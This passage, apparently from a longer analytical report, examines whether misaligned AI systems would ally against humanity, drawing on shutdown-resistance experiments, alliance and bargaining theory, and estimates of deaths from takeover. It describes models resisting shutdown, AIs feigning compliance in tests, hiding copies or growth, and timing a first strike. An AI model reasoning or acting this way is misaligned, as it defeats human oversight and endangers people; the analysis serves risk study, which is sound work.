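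Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found a simpler explanation plausible. Thorstad reports that they added an explanation of how to shut down to the strengthened requests, telling three leading models to continue running the command. The models then stopped resisting completely. They also didn't resist when told that they would be wiped to make way for a more capable system.

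That last result is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive, because a model that wanted to keep existing should resist more when it learns that the shutdown is permanent. It seems more likely that the models were trying to finish their maths problems and had conflicting instructions about whether to stop. Thorstad adds that no model in Schlatter's test had to do significant harm to continue, that this was a single study of one task, and that the persistent resistance came mostly from one model out of thirteen.

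These tests can also mislead in the other direction. A capable AI with long-term aims might let a test script shut it down, because resisting would expose its aims and a copy of it would probably still be running elsewhere. Compliance in a test is therefore weak evidence that an AI has no such aims. The models that resisted date from 2025, and the leading systems in late 2026 are considerably more capable.

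A model's resistance shows only that it acts to keep itself running. Even if models A and B both resisted every time, that would not be evidence of an alliance, because it would not show that either counts on the other.

### Shared threats and contested resources

Suppose systems A and B both have open-ended goals and aim to keep running. Each seeks five things from humans, and their interests coincide on some of these but conflict on others.

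| What each AI wants | Why A wants it, for ratings | Why B wants it, for theorems | Can both have it in full? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shutdown | A collects no ratings while off | B proves nothing while off | Yes |
| No retraining | Its company might train it to value accuracy instead | Its company might train it to write advertising copy | Yes |
| No further rival AIs | A new system could expose A or take its chips | A new system could expose B or take its chips | Yes |
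| Compute | More computers can hold more ratings | More computers can search for more proofs | No, each chip serves one at a time |
| Energy | Those computers need electricity | Those computers need electricity | No, each kilowatt-hour goes to one of them |

Economists call a good nonrival if one party can enjoy it without leaving less for anyone else. Freedom from a common threat is nonrival. If humans could no longer cut the power to the data centres where AIs A and B run, both would be safer, and A's safety would not reduce B's. Chips and electricity are rival goods. A and B could seize them together but would then have to divide them, and anything A took would be unavailable to B.

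The same instrumental reasoning can make two AIs partners or competitors. The case for a common interest is strongest when the AIs want humans to stop doing something, and weakest when they want what humans own. AIs competing for resources could still make a deal if there is far more to take than either has now. For example, half of the world's chips would be an enormous gain for a system that controls none securely.

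Even the shared threats in the table are only partly shared. A benefits if humans lose the ability to shut down A, but their ability to shut down B is useful to A because B competes with it for chips. A would prefer its own company to lose control while B's company kept control of B or retrained it into something harmless. If separate companies have separate off switches, each AI therefore has a reason to escape alone. A has a reason to free B only if the two threats are linked, for example because one government agency can switch off every data centre in the country.

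A and B could become impossible to switch off without disempowering humanity, because people could still choose their governments and run most of the economy. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes AI empowerment from human disempowerment and asks which empirical claims must hold for one to lead to the other. If humans could credibly promise never to shut them down, the two AIs might get the security they want without a revolt (see *Whether humans can be parties to a binding deal*). That promise might not be enough to meet their demand for resources, depending on what they could get by trade (see *Taking from humans compared with trading with them*).

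### Every AI as an obstacle to every other

Convergence also seems to give A and B a reason to fight each other, because everything that makes humans an obstacle to A makes B an obstacle too. B wants the same chips and might one day be able to switch A off. If both goals are open-ended, every chip B uses to search for proofs is one A can't use to get ratings, and vice versa. According to the battle royale objection, many misaligned AIs would therefore all fight one another rather than ally against humans.

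The objection gets stronger as the number of AIs grows. If ten equally strong systems expect to fight until one is left, each has a one in ten chance of winning. Updates also add rivals. If A's company releases a version that counts ratings only from verified users, the old and new versions of A want different things. Each AI also has a reason to inform on the others, because doing so would remove a competitor and earn humans' trust. And an AI that expects stronger rivals to appear every few months may decide to act early and alone, despite poor odds, rather than wait for partners.

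The usual reply is that rivals can cooperate while a common obstacle stands in their way. Suppose A and B together would defeat humanity with probability *p*, and would then share the prize equally or fight over it at even odds. Each can expect *p*/2 of the prize. A could instead attack B first, eliminate it with probability *q*, and then take on humanity alone with probability of success *p*₁. If a failed attack is fatal to A, striking first pays only when

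*q* × *p*₁ > *p*/2.

If the pair has a 60 percent chance against humanity and A alone has 20 percent, cooperation is worth 30 percent of the prize to A. Attacking B is worth at most 20 percent, even if the attack is certain to work. A leaves B alone because it needs B's help, even if it would like to attack B later. But as human resistance collapses, both chances (*p* for the pair and *p*₁ for A alone) approach 1, and A does better to attack B if the attack is more than 50 percent likely to succeed. B can foresee this, which may deter it from joining at all (see *The fear of being the next one excluded*).

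The reply thus shows that an alliance is possible despite rivalry over the final division, but not that it is likely, since the calculation leaves out A's option of staying loyal to humans or reporting B to them. The objection also goes too far in treating a fight to the death as inevitable. If a war between equals would destroy a fifth of the resources, each side could expect 40 percent of the original total from fighting and 50 percent from an even split. Both would prefer the split if something enforced it and neither AI saw getting less than everything as failure.

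Humans also protect the AIs from one another, at least while they police the data centres. Suppose that each year humans have a 10 percent chance of shutting A down, and B has only a 2 percent chance of destroying A because humans keep B in check. If the two risks are independent, A's chance of surviving the year is 0.90 × 0.98, or about 88 percent. Once humans can no longer intervene, A is safer only if B's chance of destroying it stays below about 12 percent, about six times the earlier risk. An AI that shares the wish to be rid of human control may still prefer to keep that control in place if it fears the other AIs more (see *Balance of power and balance of threat*).

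## Balance of power and balance of threat

A country often has to choose which of two others to side with when both could harm it. Systems A and B would face a similar choice, since each has reason to fear both humans and the other AI. International relations scholars have several theories about which side states join in that position. Whether these theories, applied to AIs, support the fourth premise, that AIs would prefer one another to humans as partners, depends on how strong humans still are.

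### How states choose sides

No government stands above states to protect them from one another, a condition scholars call anarchy. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that security is therefore a state's first concern. In his account, a lesser state that is free to choose joins the weaker of two coalitions because the stronger one threatens it, provided that the weaker coalition becomes strong enough to dissuade its adversaries from attacking (quoted in Walt 1988, *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation*). Scholars use the term balancing for joining others against the strongest or most threatening party. The opposite, bandwagoning, is joining the stronger side for safety or a share of the gains.

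Stephen Walt, also a political scientist, thought that power alone predicted some alliances badly. Early in the First World War, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9 percent of the world's industrial production, against 19.2 percent for Germany and Austria. The United States later joined the stronger side, raising its share to 51.7 percent even after Russia dropped out. Walt argued that other states considered Germany more dangerous, despite its side being less powerful, because it acted more aggressively.

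*The Origins of Alliances* (Walt, 1987) proposed that states balance against threats, and that how threatening a state is depends on its aggregate power, proximity, offensive capability and perceived intentions. Walt's 1985 article, *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power*, explains that joining the dominant state is risky because the smaller partner has to trust it to stay benevolent. The smaller state is safer with allies that can't easily dominate it. Walt also found that shared ideology is a weaker motive for alliance than fear, and that some ideologies divide the states that share them, as communism divided the Soviet Union and China. If AIs behaved like states, being the same kind of thing would matter less to them than which party could hurt them.

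Randall Schweller thought Walt had left out greed. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller 1994) argues that states balance to keep what they have but usually bandwagon to get something new. Italy declared war on France in 1940 mainly for gain rather than safety, and Stalin was eager to fight Japan in 1945 mainly for spoils that others had done most of the fighting to win. Schweller distinguishes satisfied states from revisionist ones, which want more than they have. An AI with an open-ended goal like A's is much more like a revisionist state than like the security-seeking states in Waltz's theory.

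States that agree on who the threat is may still fail to act together. When Germany occupied the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's occasion to take the lead. In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, Christensen and Snyder (1990) call this buck-passing, where a state leaves the job of stopping an aggressor to someone else. Before 1914 the great powers had made the opposite mistake, chain-ganging, in which each state follows a reckless ally into war because it can't survive the ally's defeat. Christensen and Snyder attribute the difference to whether leaders believed attack was easier than defence. If they did, they thought an ally could collapse quickly and that they had to join its war at once, but if they believed defence was easier, they thought they could let the ally fight alone for a while. Christensen and Snyder argue that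 leaders were wrong about which was easier in both periods.

### Three stages of human strength

To apply these theories, suppose A is the leading AI and B is a weaker one deciding whom to join. The table shows the threat to B from humans and from A, scored from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The scores are invented for illustration, and adding them is a simplification.

| Factor | Humans control the data centres | Humans and AIs roughly matched | AIs far stronger |
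|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate power | Humans 5, A 1 | Humans 3, A 3 | Humans 1, A 5 |
| Proximity (access to B's hardware and networks) | Humans 5, A 2 | Humans 4, A 3 | Humans 2, A 4 |
| Offensive capability | Humans 5, A 1 | Humans 3, A 4 | Humans 1, A 5 |
| Perceived intentions | Humans 4, A 3 | Humans 4, A 3 | Humans 4, A 3 |
| Total | Humans 19, A 7 | Humans 14, A 13 | Humans 8, A 17 |

**While humans control the data centres**, they are the greater danger on every factor. Under both Waltz's theory and Walt's, humans are therefore the party for A and B to unite against. But Waltz's condition fails because A and B together are still too weak to deter anyone. Walt's conditions fail too. As Schweller summarizes them, balancing is most likely when a state is strong, credible allies are available and the outcome of the war is still in doubt. B is weak, can't easily tell whether A is a credible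 ally, and would almost certainly lose. B would therefore probably obey, at least for now. Humans can also reward its obedience, for example by deploying it more widely, so it has a reason to serve them even if it doesn't fear them. And if someone is going to risk a revolt, B would rather it were A (see *Collective action and the problem of who moves first*).

**When humans and AIs are roughly matched**, Waltz's theory gives no clear answer, because neither humans nor A is stronger. In Walt's theory, B's choice depends on intentions. If B believed a human promise and humans' score for intentions fell from 4 to 2, A would become the greater threat by 13 points to 12. At the other two stages, no change in intentions would change which one is the greater threat. Human promises and hostility therefore influence B's choice most at this stage.

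B's help might also decide who wins. Schweller describes a state in this position as a kingmaker, which sells its services to the highest bidder, and humans can bid as well as A can. Much depends on how quickly an attack could succeed. If a cyberattack could destroy A within an hour, waiting would be dangerous for B because it would soon face humans alone, so it might have to follow A into a war that A had started recklessly. If A could hold out for months in well-defended data centres, B would do better to stay out while A and the humans wore each other down.

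**Once AIs are far stronger than humans**, A is the main threat to B. Both balancing theories now predict an alliance against A between B and any other AIs that fear A. Humans would share the aim, but with a power score of 1 they would add little. B might accept their help, ignore them, or take their chips to fight A better. AIs could therefore unite against the leading AI without protecting humans.

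Even that prediction fails if A is too far ahead. Fiammenghi (2011), in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, argues that a state's security first rises with its power, because it can deter rivals and recruit allies. Its security then falls as allies defect and opponents mobilize, but rises again when the state is so strong that no coalition could defeat it and the others must bandwagon. If A reached that point, B would join A, and A's aims would largely determine what happened to humans. To humans, this could look just like an alliance of AIs against humanity, although B would be acting out of fear of A.

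The two balancing theories thus suggest that AIs would ally against humans mainly in the first stage and early in the second. After that, they suggest an alliance against the leading AI, unless it is too powerful for anyone to counter.

### Dangerous enough to fear, weak enough to beat

The alliance argument requires humans to be dangerous enough to be worth uniting against, yet weak enough for the alliance to beat. These conditions are in tension, because the more power humans have, the more reason AI systems have to unite against them and the less likely the alliance is to win.

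A simple model shows how briefly two AIs might both be able to beat humans together and fear humans more than each other. Suppose that strengths add up, that humans act as one party, and that each AI fears whichever other party is strongest. Two equally strong AIs can beat humans together once humans have less than half of the total strength. Each AI fears humans most only while humans have more than a third, because below that the other AI is stronger than humanity. Both conditions therefore hold only while the AIs' combined strength is between one and two times humanity's. If that ratio doubled every year, the period would last one year.

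The period would be shorter if the AIs were unequal. If A is twice as strong as B, B starts to fear A more than humans when the human share drops below 40 percent, which takes about seven months at the same rate of growth. More AIs would lengthen the period. With ten equal AIs, humans remain the strongest single party until their share falls to one eleventh, which takes a little over three years, though at the start all ten AIs would have to join the alliance (see *Winning coalitions and the bargaining value of a weak player*).

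One critic of takeover arguments granted in an online debate that AIs could easily kill everyone if they all ganged up on humans, but thought there would then be almost no point, because humans would no longer be a threat. He compared the idea that AIs would attack for that reason to the idea that Jeff Bezos has a reason to steal from a minimum-wage worker because the worker threatens his power. He argues more broadly that AIs could get rich lawfully and would want to keep property rights secure (see *Taking from humans compared with trading with them*). He does worry about war between AIs, which could kill a great many people even if no one set out to disempower them.

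His argument is a good answer to the claim that superintelligent AIs would unite out of fear of humans. It is less convincing as a reason to think they would leave humans alone, because as humans become relatively weaker, fighting them becomes less dangerous as well as less beneficial. Suppose that at the matched stage a war would free B from a 10 percent risk of destruction by humans, but carry a 30 percent risk that B is destroyed in the fighting. Later, humans are a hundred times less dangerous, so the war would remove a risk of only 0.1 percent. If the war now carries a risk of 0.01 percent, B has a better reason to fight than before. Weakness would protect humans only if attacking them still did B more harm than good, perhaps because other AIs would object or because the attack would distract B from its conflict with A.

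Defenders of the alliance argument have three replies. One is that the middle period is enough, because an alliance needs only one opportunity and the two conditions don't have to hold for long if the AIs are ready. Rendall and colleagues hold that the only chance to stop a misaligned superintelligence would come before it reached that level. Humans who believe this have most reason to act during the middle period, so they would seem most hostile when their intentions matter most to B. But A and B would need to recognize the period while they were in it. They would have to estimate human strength, each other's strength and the rate of change well enough to risk everything on those estimates.

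The second reply is that humans might be weak and still dangerous, because they can build new AIs. MIRI made this point about a single superintelligence. In Walt's terms, humans can keep a high offensive capability after losing most of their power. A few thousand people with a large data centre and the right training methods could seriously threaten AIs that no army could harm. If so, the difficulty largely disappears, since AIs could still have reason to stop humans long after humans become easy to defeat.

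This reply is weaker when there are several AIs. By the last stage, A can build a new rival to B much better than humans can, including by upgrading itself, so a human laboratory would add little to the danger B already faces. The reply also doesn't show that the AIs would need to kill anyone or take everything. If they feared only new rivals, they could seize the chip factories and largest data centres and otherwise ignore people, though that might still amount to disempowerment.

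The third reply, based on Schweller's bandwagoning for profit, doesn't require a threat. Mussolini could want French territory in 1940 whether or not he feared France. If A were about to overpower humanity, B could join late, take little risk and claim a share of the chips and power plants. Schweller calls this "predatory buck-passing" because the latecomer free-rides on someone else's attack. On this account, human weakness encourages an alliance, whereas in Walt's theory it removes the motive for one.

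Spoils are the best answer to the difficulty, but they make B's motive profit rather than fear. That motive depends on how much humans own that B couldn't get more easily another way, whereas fear could have motivated B even if humans owned nothing. The profit motive also applies to targets other than humans. A weak AI with a large stock of chips would be just as attractive, and A and the humans might agree to divide what B has. An AI that joins for profit needs to be fairly sure that it won't be the next target (see *The fear of being the next one excluded*).

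### How AIs differ from states

Rendall and colleagues point out that common arguments for expecting advanced AI to seek power resemble Waltz's account of states. But Waltz accepted in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that a theory no longer applies once the conditions it assumes have changed. At least four of those conditions are different for AIs.

The most important difference is that AIs run on hardware that humans own and maintain. A state has its own territory, taxes and army. In the first stage A and B have nothing comparable, and humans can shut them down and have authority over them much as a government has over its citizens. Waltz's theory is about states under anarchy, so strictly speaking it doesn't cover this case. The political scientist Steven David's concept of omnibalancing fits better. Schweller explains that David studied leaders of fragile Third World states,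 whose most dangerous enemies may be at home. Such a leader may side with a hostile foreign power to survive a domestic threat. B's most dangerous enemy is also at home, since its own developer is more likely than any rival to delete it. B might therefore cooperate with A, even though it distrusts A too. But it might equally turn to another company or a foreign government, as Agent-4 does in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, so omnibalancing gives no reason to expect B to choose AI partners over human ones.

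AIs may also depend on people well after they become stronger. If people still ran the power stations and chip factories in the matched stage, B would risk its own supply of electricity and chips by attacking them. The table's scores for power would then overstate how free A and B were to act, and the middle period would start later than a comparison of abilities suggests.

Unlike a state, which has one territory to lose, an AI with copies in several countries can survive the loss of any one data centre. This makes humans less threatening to B if B has already escaped, and more threatening if it hasn't, because humans have strong reason to prevent the first copy. Copying also lets A use captured chips to add to its strength almost at once. A state may need years to make use of a conquered province, which gives its neighbours time to respond, whereas B might have only days if A seized half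 the world's chips.

Fast growth causes a similar problem for any alliance. Walt's theory assumes that states can see who is becoming dangerous, and in his 1985 article he warns that they risk their survival if they fail to curb a potential hegemon before it becomes too strong. AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, and Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of its capabilities as imprecise and often wrong. B could join A against humans and find a month later that A is the greater threat. If B foresees this, it may refuse to join. It may also decide that A is already too dangerous and go to the humans while they can still act against A.

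Finally, proximity for states is mostly a matter of distance, and an ocean makes a powerful country less frightening. AIs have no territory separating them, so the equivalent for B is access, meaning who can log in to the machines that run it, enter the building, or send it data that it has to process. In the first stage, humans can do all three. A might have very little access to B if their companies keep separate networks, or a great deal if both systems run in the same cloud provider's data centres. Developers can change how much access AIs have to each other. Keeping them apart would make it harder for them to plan together, but would also make each less afraid of the other.

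### How well the theories predict for states

Even for states, the theories have a mixed record. Walt surveyed alliances in the Middle East and Southwest Asia and found that balancing was far more common than bandwagoning. Schweller replies that this result is partly due to the choice of cases. Walt examined only states under a significant external threat and defined bandwagoning as giving in to that threat, so he did not count states that joined the stronger side for profit. This matters for AIs because the alliance argument relies on the profit motive when humans are weak.

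Other scholars dispute how common balancing is. The historian Paul Schroeder denies that it is the usual response, as Fiammenghi notes, and Robert Kaufman points to how slowly the democracies acted against Hitler. Walt answers that Hitler's intentions were unclear until 1938 and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939. Vasquez (1997), in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, argues more broadly that research on balancing is degenerating, because its defenders keep adding propositions to explain away failures and won't specify which result would prove the theory false. The three-stage analysis is open to the same criticism if a writer can switch the explanation from fear to greed whenever humans become too weak to fear.

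The most damaging evidence comes from *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010), which compares alliances over the last five centuries. Coalitions against the leading power were common within Europe but much less common in the global maritime system. There, greater concentrations of power led to fewer and smaller coalitions against the leader, and states allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers.

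Which pattern AIs would follow depends on what the strongest party wants from the others. Humans are the strongest party in the first stage. If they offer AIs continued operation and useful work, they are more like a trading sea power, and many AIs might side with them despite their strength. If they plan to delete every AI whose goals they dislike, a misaligned AI would see them more as European states saw an expanding neighbour. The same reasoning applies to A later. If A needs every chip for its ratings, it would threaten B much as an expanding state threatens its neighbour's territory, and B would have reason to resist it. If A is content to trade, it could gather followers, and nobody would be left to balance against it on humanity's behalf.

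## Taking from humans compared with trading with them

The second premise of the alliance argument is that an alliance of AIs able to overpower humans would do better by taking from them than by trading with them. Whether that is true depends on the odds of winning, the damage a war would do, the terms humans offer, and how much more the AIs value a large share of resources than a smaller one.

### A gamble compared with a certain share

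Treat the alliance as a single party for now. Suppose that seizure succeeds with probability *p* and destroys a fraction *c* of all resources, and that a failed attempt leaves the alliance with nothing. Trade would give it a share *t* of the total for certain. If the AIs value resources in proportion to the amount, seizure pays when

*p* × (1 − *c*) > *t*.

If seizure has a 90 percent chance of success and destroys 5 percent of all resources, it is worth 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 of the total, which is more than the 0.8 share the alliance would get by trading. Suppose that value rises with the square root of resources, so that four times as many chips are worth only twice as much. Seizure is then worth 0.9 × √0.95 = 0.877 and trade is worth √0.8 = 0.894. With the same odds, damage and offer, this alliance prefers to trade because the extra resources from victory matter less to it.

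The table shows the smallest share that would keep each kind of alliance peaceful if war destroyed 5 percent of the total.

| Chance that seizure succeeds | Value proportional to resources | Value rising with the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28.5% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 23.8% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 77.0% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 93.1% |

Diminishing returns make peace much cheaper when a war would be risky, but hardly any cheaper when the AIs are almost sure to win.

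Members of one alliance may also value resources differently. Suppose A values resources proportionally, B has the square-root preference, and they would split everything equally. If humans offer them 80 percent jointly, A wants to fight and B wants to accept. If B takes its 40 percent and leaves, A has to fight alone but would keep whatever it won. A would still attack if its chance of winning alone were above 42 percent, since 0.42 × 0.95 is about 0.4, its share of the offer. Otherwise, an offer that satisfies B is enough to keep both from attacking.

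*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, proposes training AIs to have diminishing returns to wealth, in case they turn out misaligned. An AI without diminishing returns that had even odds of taking over the universe would want more than half of it in exchange for staying peaceful, and might not believe anyone who promised that much. The paper recommends a utility function with a ceiling, 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars. Such an AI gets nearly all the value it can from the first few hundred dollars. If it thought a revolt had a 50 percent chance of success and humans had a 51 percent chance of keeping their word, a promise of about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day spread over time, would be enough.

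Humans' promise to pay works only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win, and alliances make this condition harder to meet. If A alone has a 50 percent chance of winning but A and B together have 90 percent, no sum would keep the pair peaceful if they think humans are only 51 percent likely to pay. Diminishing returns also make it easier for AIs to share the spoils. An AI that is content with $394 loses almost nothing by splitting the universe with ten partners. Small shares can therefore secure other AIs' help just as small payments from humans can secure peace, and the outcome depends on whose promises are more believable.

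### Why a bargain usually beats fighting

The comparison so far treats the humans' offer as fixed, but humans who expect to lose a war have good reason to offer more. The political scientist James Fearon built an influential theory of war on this point. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he asks why rational states ever fight. Both sides lose something by fighting, so whatever the result, both would have been better off agreeing to it in advance.

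In his example, two parties have to divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each party, so both would rather accept any split that gives each at least $31 than fight. In general, if one side would win with probability *p* and war would cost the two sides *c*₁ and *c*₂, both would rather accept any settlement that gives that side a share between *p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂ than fight.

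If an alliance of AIs has a 90 percent chance of winning a war that destroys 5 percent of the total, fighting is worth 85.5 percent of the total to the AIs and 9.5 percent to the humans. Both sides do better with any deal that leaves humans between 9.5 and 14.5 percent. The offer of 80 percent to the AIs fails because they expect more from fighting, but an offer of 86 percent would have prevented the war. The range of deals is exactly as wide as the fraction that war would destroy, so there is always some deal that both sides prefer, but stronger AIs get more of the total.

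This result holds whatever the parties want, so different goals alone are not enough to explain a war. It assumes that neither side likes to gamble and that they can divide what they are fighting over. An AI that saw anything short of total control as worthless would reject every deal. Fearon doubts that many state leaders have liked to gamble, though Hitler may be an exception. He also doubts that many disputes are indivisible, since parties can pay each other or draw lots, as Mafia dons reportedly did to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that even stakes that seem indivisible cause war only because the parties can't bind themselves to a deal.

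### What prevents a bargain

Rational parties may still fight if they have private information and a reason to misrepresent it. If each side in the $100 example is sure of victory, each expects war to be worth $80, and no split will satisfy both. Fearon gives the example of the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe its claims about its army, and revealing its plan would have made the plan less likely to work.

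A secret AI alliance would be in much the same position as Japan. Its strength might depend on hidden copies, or on nobody knowing that A and B were cooperating. To get better terms, it would have to reveal some of this, and humans could respond by shutting both systems down. But if it stayed hidden, humans would offer too little. Suppose the AIs put their chance of winning at 90 percent and humans put it at 50 percent. The AIs then want at least 85.5 percent of the total and the humans want at least 47.5 percent. Those demands add up to 133 percent, so no split would satisfy both.

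Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's theory to AIs and expects disagreements about who would win to be unusually common. AIs and humans have never fought a war, and there is no obvious way to turn benchmark scores into odds of victory. They may also analyse the same evidence differently. Goldstein thinks many people will assume that AIs can only be docile, and so see no need to bargain with them.

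Even parties that agree about how strong each side is can have a commitment problem, meaning that one of them would later have a reason to break a deal that both now prefer to war. AIs are likely to become stronger, which makes their promises hard to believe. Suppose the AIs would have a 40 percent chance of winning a war this year and a 90 percent chance from next year on. Humans who fight now can expect 57 percent of everything from then on. Humans who settle can get at most 14.5 percent after this year. Even if the AIs gave them everything for the first year, humans who cared about more than roughly the next two years would do better to fight. The AIs can foresee this, so they may strike first or hide how quickly they are improving.

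A large advantage for whoever attacks first can also rule out a deal. If the alliance would win 90 percent of the time by attacking first but only 40 percent of the time if humans did, the AIs would want 85.5 percent to stay peaceful and the humans would want 57 percent, which adds up to more than 100 percent. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each shoot the other in the back given the chance. He thinks that among states such advantages more often narrow the range of workable deals than eliminate it. The advantage of attacking first could be larger with AIs if a cyberattack could disable most of the other side's defences, or if humans could cut the power to every data centre at once.

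Some concessions would change which side would win a conflict. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it feared that Stalin would use them to demand more. Goldstein sees the same difficulty in bargaining over an AI's off-switch or its freedom to improve itself. Misaligned AIs would badly want both concessions, but humans couldn't grant even part of either without becoming weaker in the next round of bargaining. Someone would also have to enforce any deal (see *Whether humans can be parties to a binding deal*).

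Goldstein doubts that the two sides could limit a war if one started. Armies have sometimes spared cities and civilians, partly because each side had its own to lose. Such limits serve as focal points, which are arrangements that parties choose because each expects the others to find them obvious. But AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory, and their data centres may be in the middle of human cities. The prospect of total war should make both sides more willing to settle beforehand, since *c* would be larger, but only if they foresee it.

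Goldstein restricts his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. According to The Debrief, he expects conflict to become rational for them once they control so many resources that their chance of success outweighs the advantage humans get from designing them to be shut down. When the gap in power is extreme, he argues, the stronger side loses so little by fighting that strategic models no longer apply, as when people step on anthills.

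### What humans could sell

"We don't trade with ants" is a common reply to the hope that powerful AIs would trade with people. Grace (2023), in a piece with that title, argues that we don't because we can't tell ants what we want or what we would pay, rather than because they have nothing to offer. AIs, by contrast, can talk to us. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or chasing other insects off crops. Grace estimates that a million of them would eat about $3 worth of food a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5. She adds that even a very weak party can offer to get out of the way. If we could tell ants to leave the house in return for a plate of honey, both sides would gain.

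Grace is right about why we don't hire ants, but this helps humans less than it might seem. Communication makes threats possible as well as offers, and someone who could talk to ants might order them to leave instead of offering them honey. Ants can also do things that people can't, whereas Grace accepts that AIs will probably be able to do everything humans do at some point, though perhaps long after they become powerful.

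Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage is supposed to show that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at every job. Suppose that in an hour system B can write 60 reports or repair 6 servers, while a human technician can write one report or repair one server. B gives up ten reports for each server it repairs, while the technician gives up only one. If B writes the technician five reports in exchange for each repair, both gain. An alliance that killed or imprisoned all the technicians would have to do their work itself.

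### Wages, land and energy

The technician in the example might not earn a living wage, because B will never pay more for a repair than it would cost B to do the job. If an hour of B's time, including any robot it needs, costs 60 cents, a ten-minute repair costs B 10 cents. A technician who repairs one server an hour can't earn more than 10 cents an hour. B's time is expensive only while it is scarce, and its price will fall towards the cost of chips and electricity once companies can easily run more copies of B.

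Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, makes the general argument in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. In a competitive market, wages match what one more worker adds to total output. AIs that can do every job would greatly increase the supply of workers while land and energy stayed scarce, so each additional worker would add less. Faster innovation might keep wages up for many years, but he doubts it could do so forever. He gave a one in three chance that within 20 years human wages would fall below the level needed to survive, and a two in three chance that they would within 100. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* adds that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one.

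Low wages needn't make people poor, because they could live on rent, dividends or government payments. But much of that income comes from property, which an alliance of AIs could take. The theory of comparative advantage describes the gains from trade relative to no trade, and leaves out the option of theft. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, accepts the arithmetic of comparative advantage but points out that it didn't protect Native Americans, whose labour wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on.

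Suppose an alliance pays a household $15 a day for services worth $20, and computers on the household's land, using its electricity, could produce $100 a day for the alliance. Buying the services gains the alliance $5 a day, while seizing the property gains it $100 a day minus the expense of taking and holding it. The alliance could also rent the property, which might make the household rich, but seizure would save the rent. The household is therefore protected by the losses that seizure would bring the alliance. These could include punishment by other AIs that want property rights to remain secure (see *The fear of being the next one excluded*).

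### Killing, dispossessing, ignoring or sparing humans

An alliance that overpowered humans would still have to decide what to do with them. Some options would be much worse for the alliance than others.

| Choice | What happens to people | Main cost to the alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | Most or all of them die | Fighting, and the loss of human workers |
| Dispossessing | They live, but lose their chips, power plants and political control | Guarding people who might resist or build new AIs |
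| Ignoring | They keep what the AIs don't yet need | Little at first, but people remain a possible threat |
| Sparing | They keep a habitat they can live in | Slower growth and a tiny share of resources |

AIs would lose the most by killing people while they still depend on them. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* argues that if everyone in a society like today's suddenly died, the AI responsible would probably be doomed too. However, Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, expects less powerful AIs to kill a larger share of people, because otherwise it would be harder for them to be confident of victory. An alliance that needs human workers but can't safely control them has a reason to wait, or to dispossess people gradually.

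Ignoring people could eventually kill them as well, as in MIRI's example of industrial waste and heat. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares add that AIs might surround the Sun with solar collectors, which would block most of Earth's sunlight unless the AIs deliberately left a gap. So leaving people alone is a stable choice only for AIs that don't expand very far.

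Sparing people would take very few resources by comparison. Earth intercepts one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, and keeping eight billion human bodies running takes about 800 gigawatts. Greenblatt thinks the AIs would lose the most from a delay in industrial growth, probably of less than a month, which would forfeit less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Preserving Earth's environment would take more than keeping people in shelters, but probably still less than a billionth of those resources. Keeping people only as digital copies of their minds might take about a trillionth.

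AIs that could spare humanity at little loss to themselves would still need a reason to do so. Yudkowsky compares the share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth to $77 of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, and Arnault won't hand over $77 just because he can afford it. Greenblatt guesses an 85 percent chance that AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they care a little or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward them for it. A commenter on his notes put the chance that they would care even slightly at no more than 10 to 15 percent.

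Greenblatt estimates that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of all people on average and has a 25 percent chance of causing extinction. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back rather than let industrial expansion kill them. If he is right, the main danger to people's lives comes from the fighting, and it matters less that the AIs would give up little by sparing people afterwards.

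The number of AIs also affects how much each would give up by protecting people. Greenblatt warns that slight concern for people may not be enough if several AIs are racing to expand and can't coordinate. Suppose A and B each double their industry every month. If A pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up half the size of B and could lose its independence, while a united alliance would lose almost nothing from the same delay. Humans would therefore be safer under an alliance that kept its agreements than under one that fell apart after winning. In a stable alliance, B could use its own share to keep people alive even if A didn't care about them.

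### The debate over a negotiated settlement

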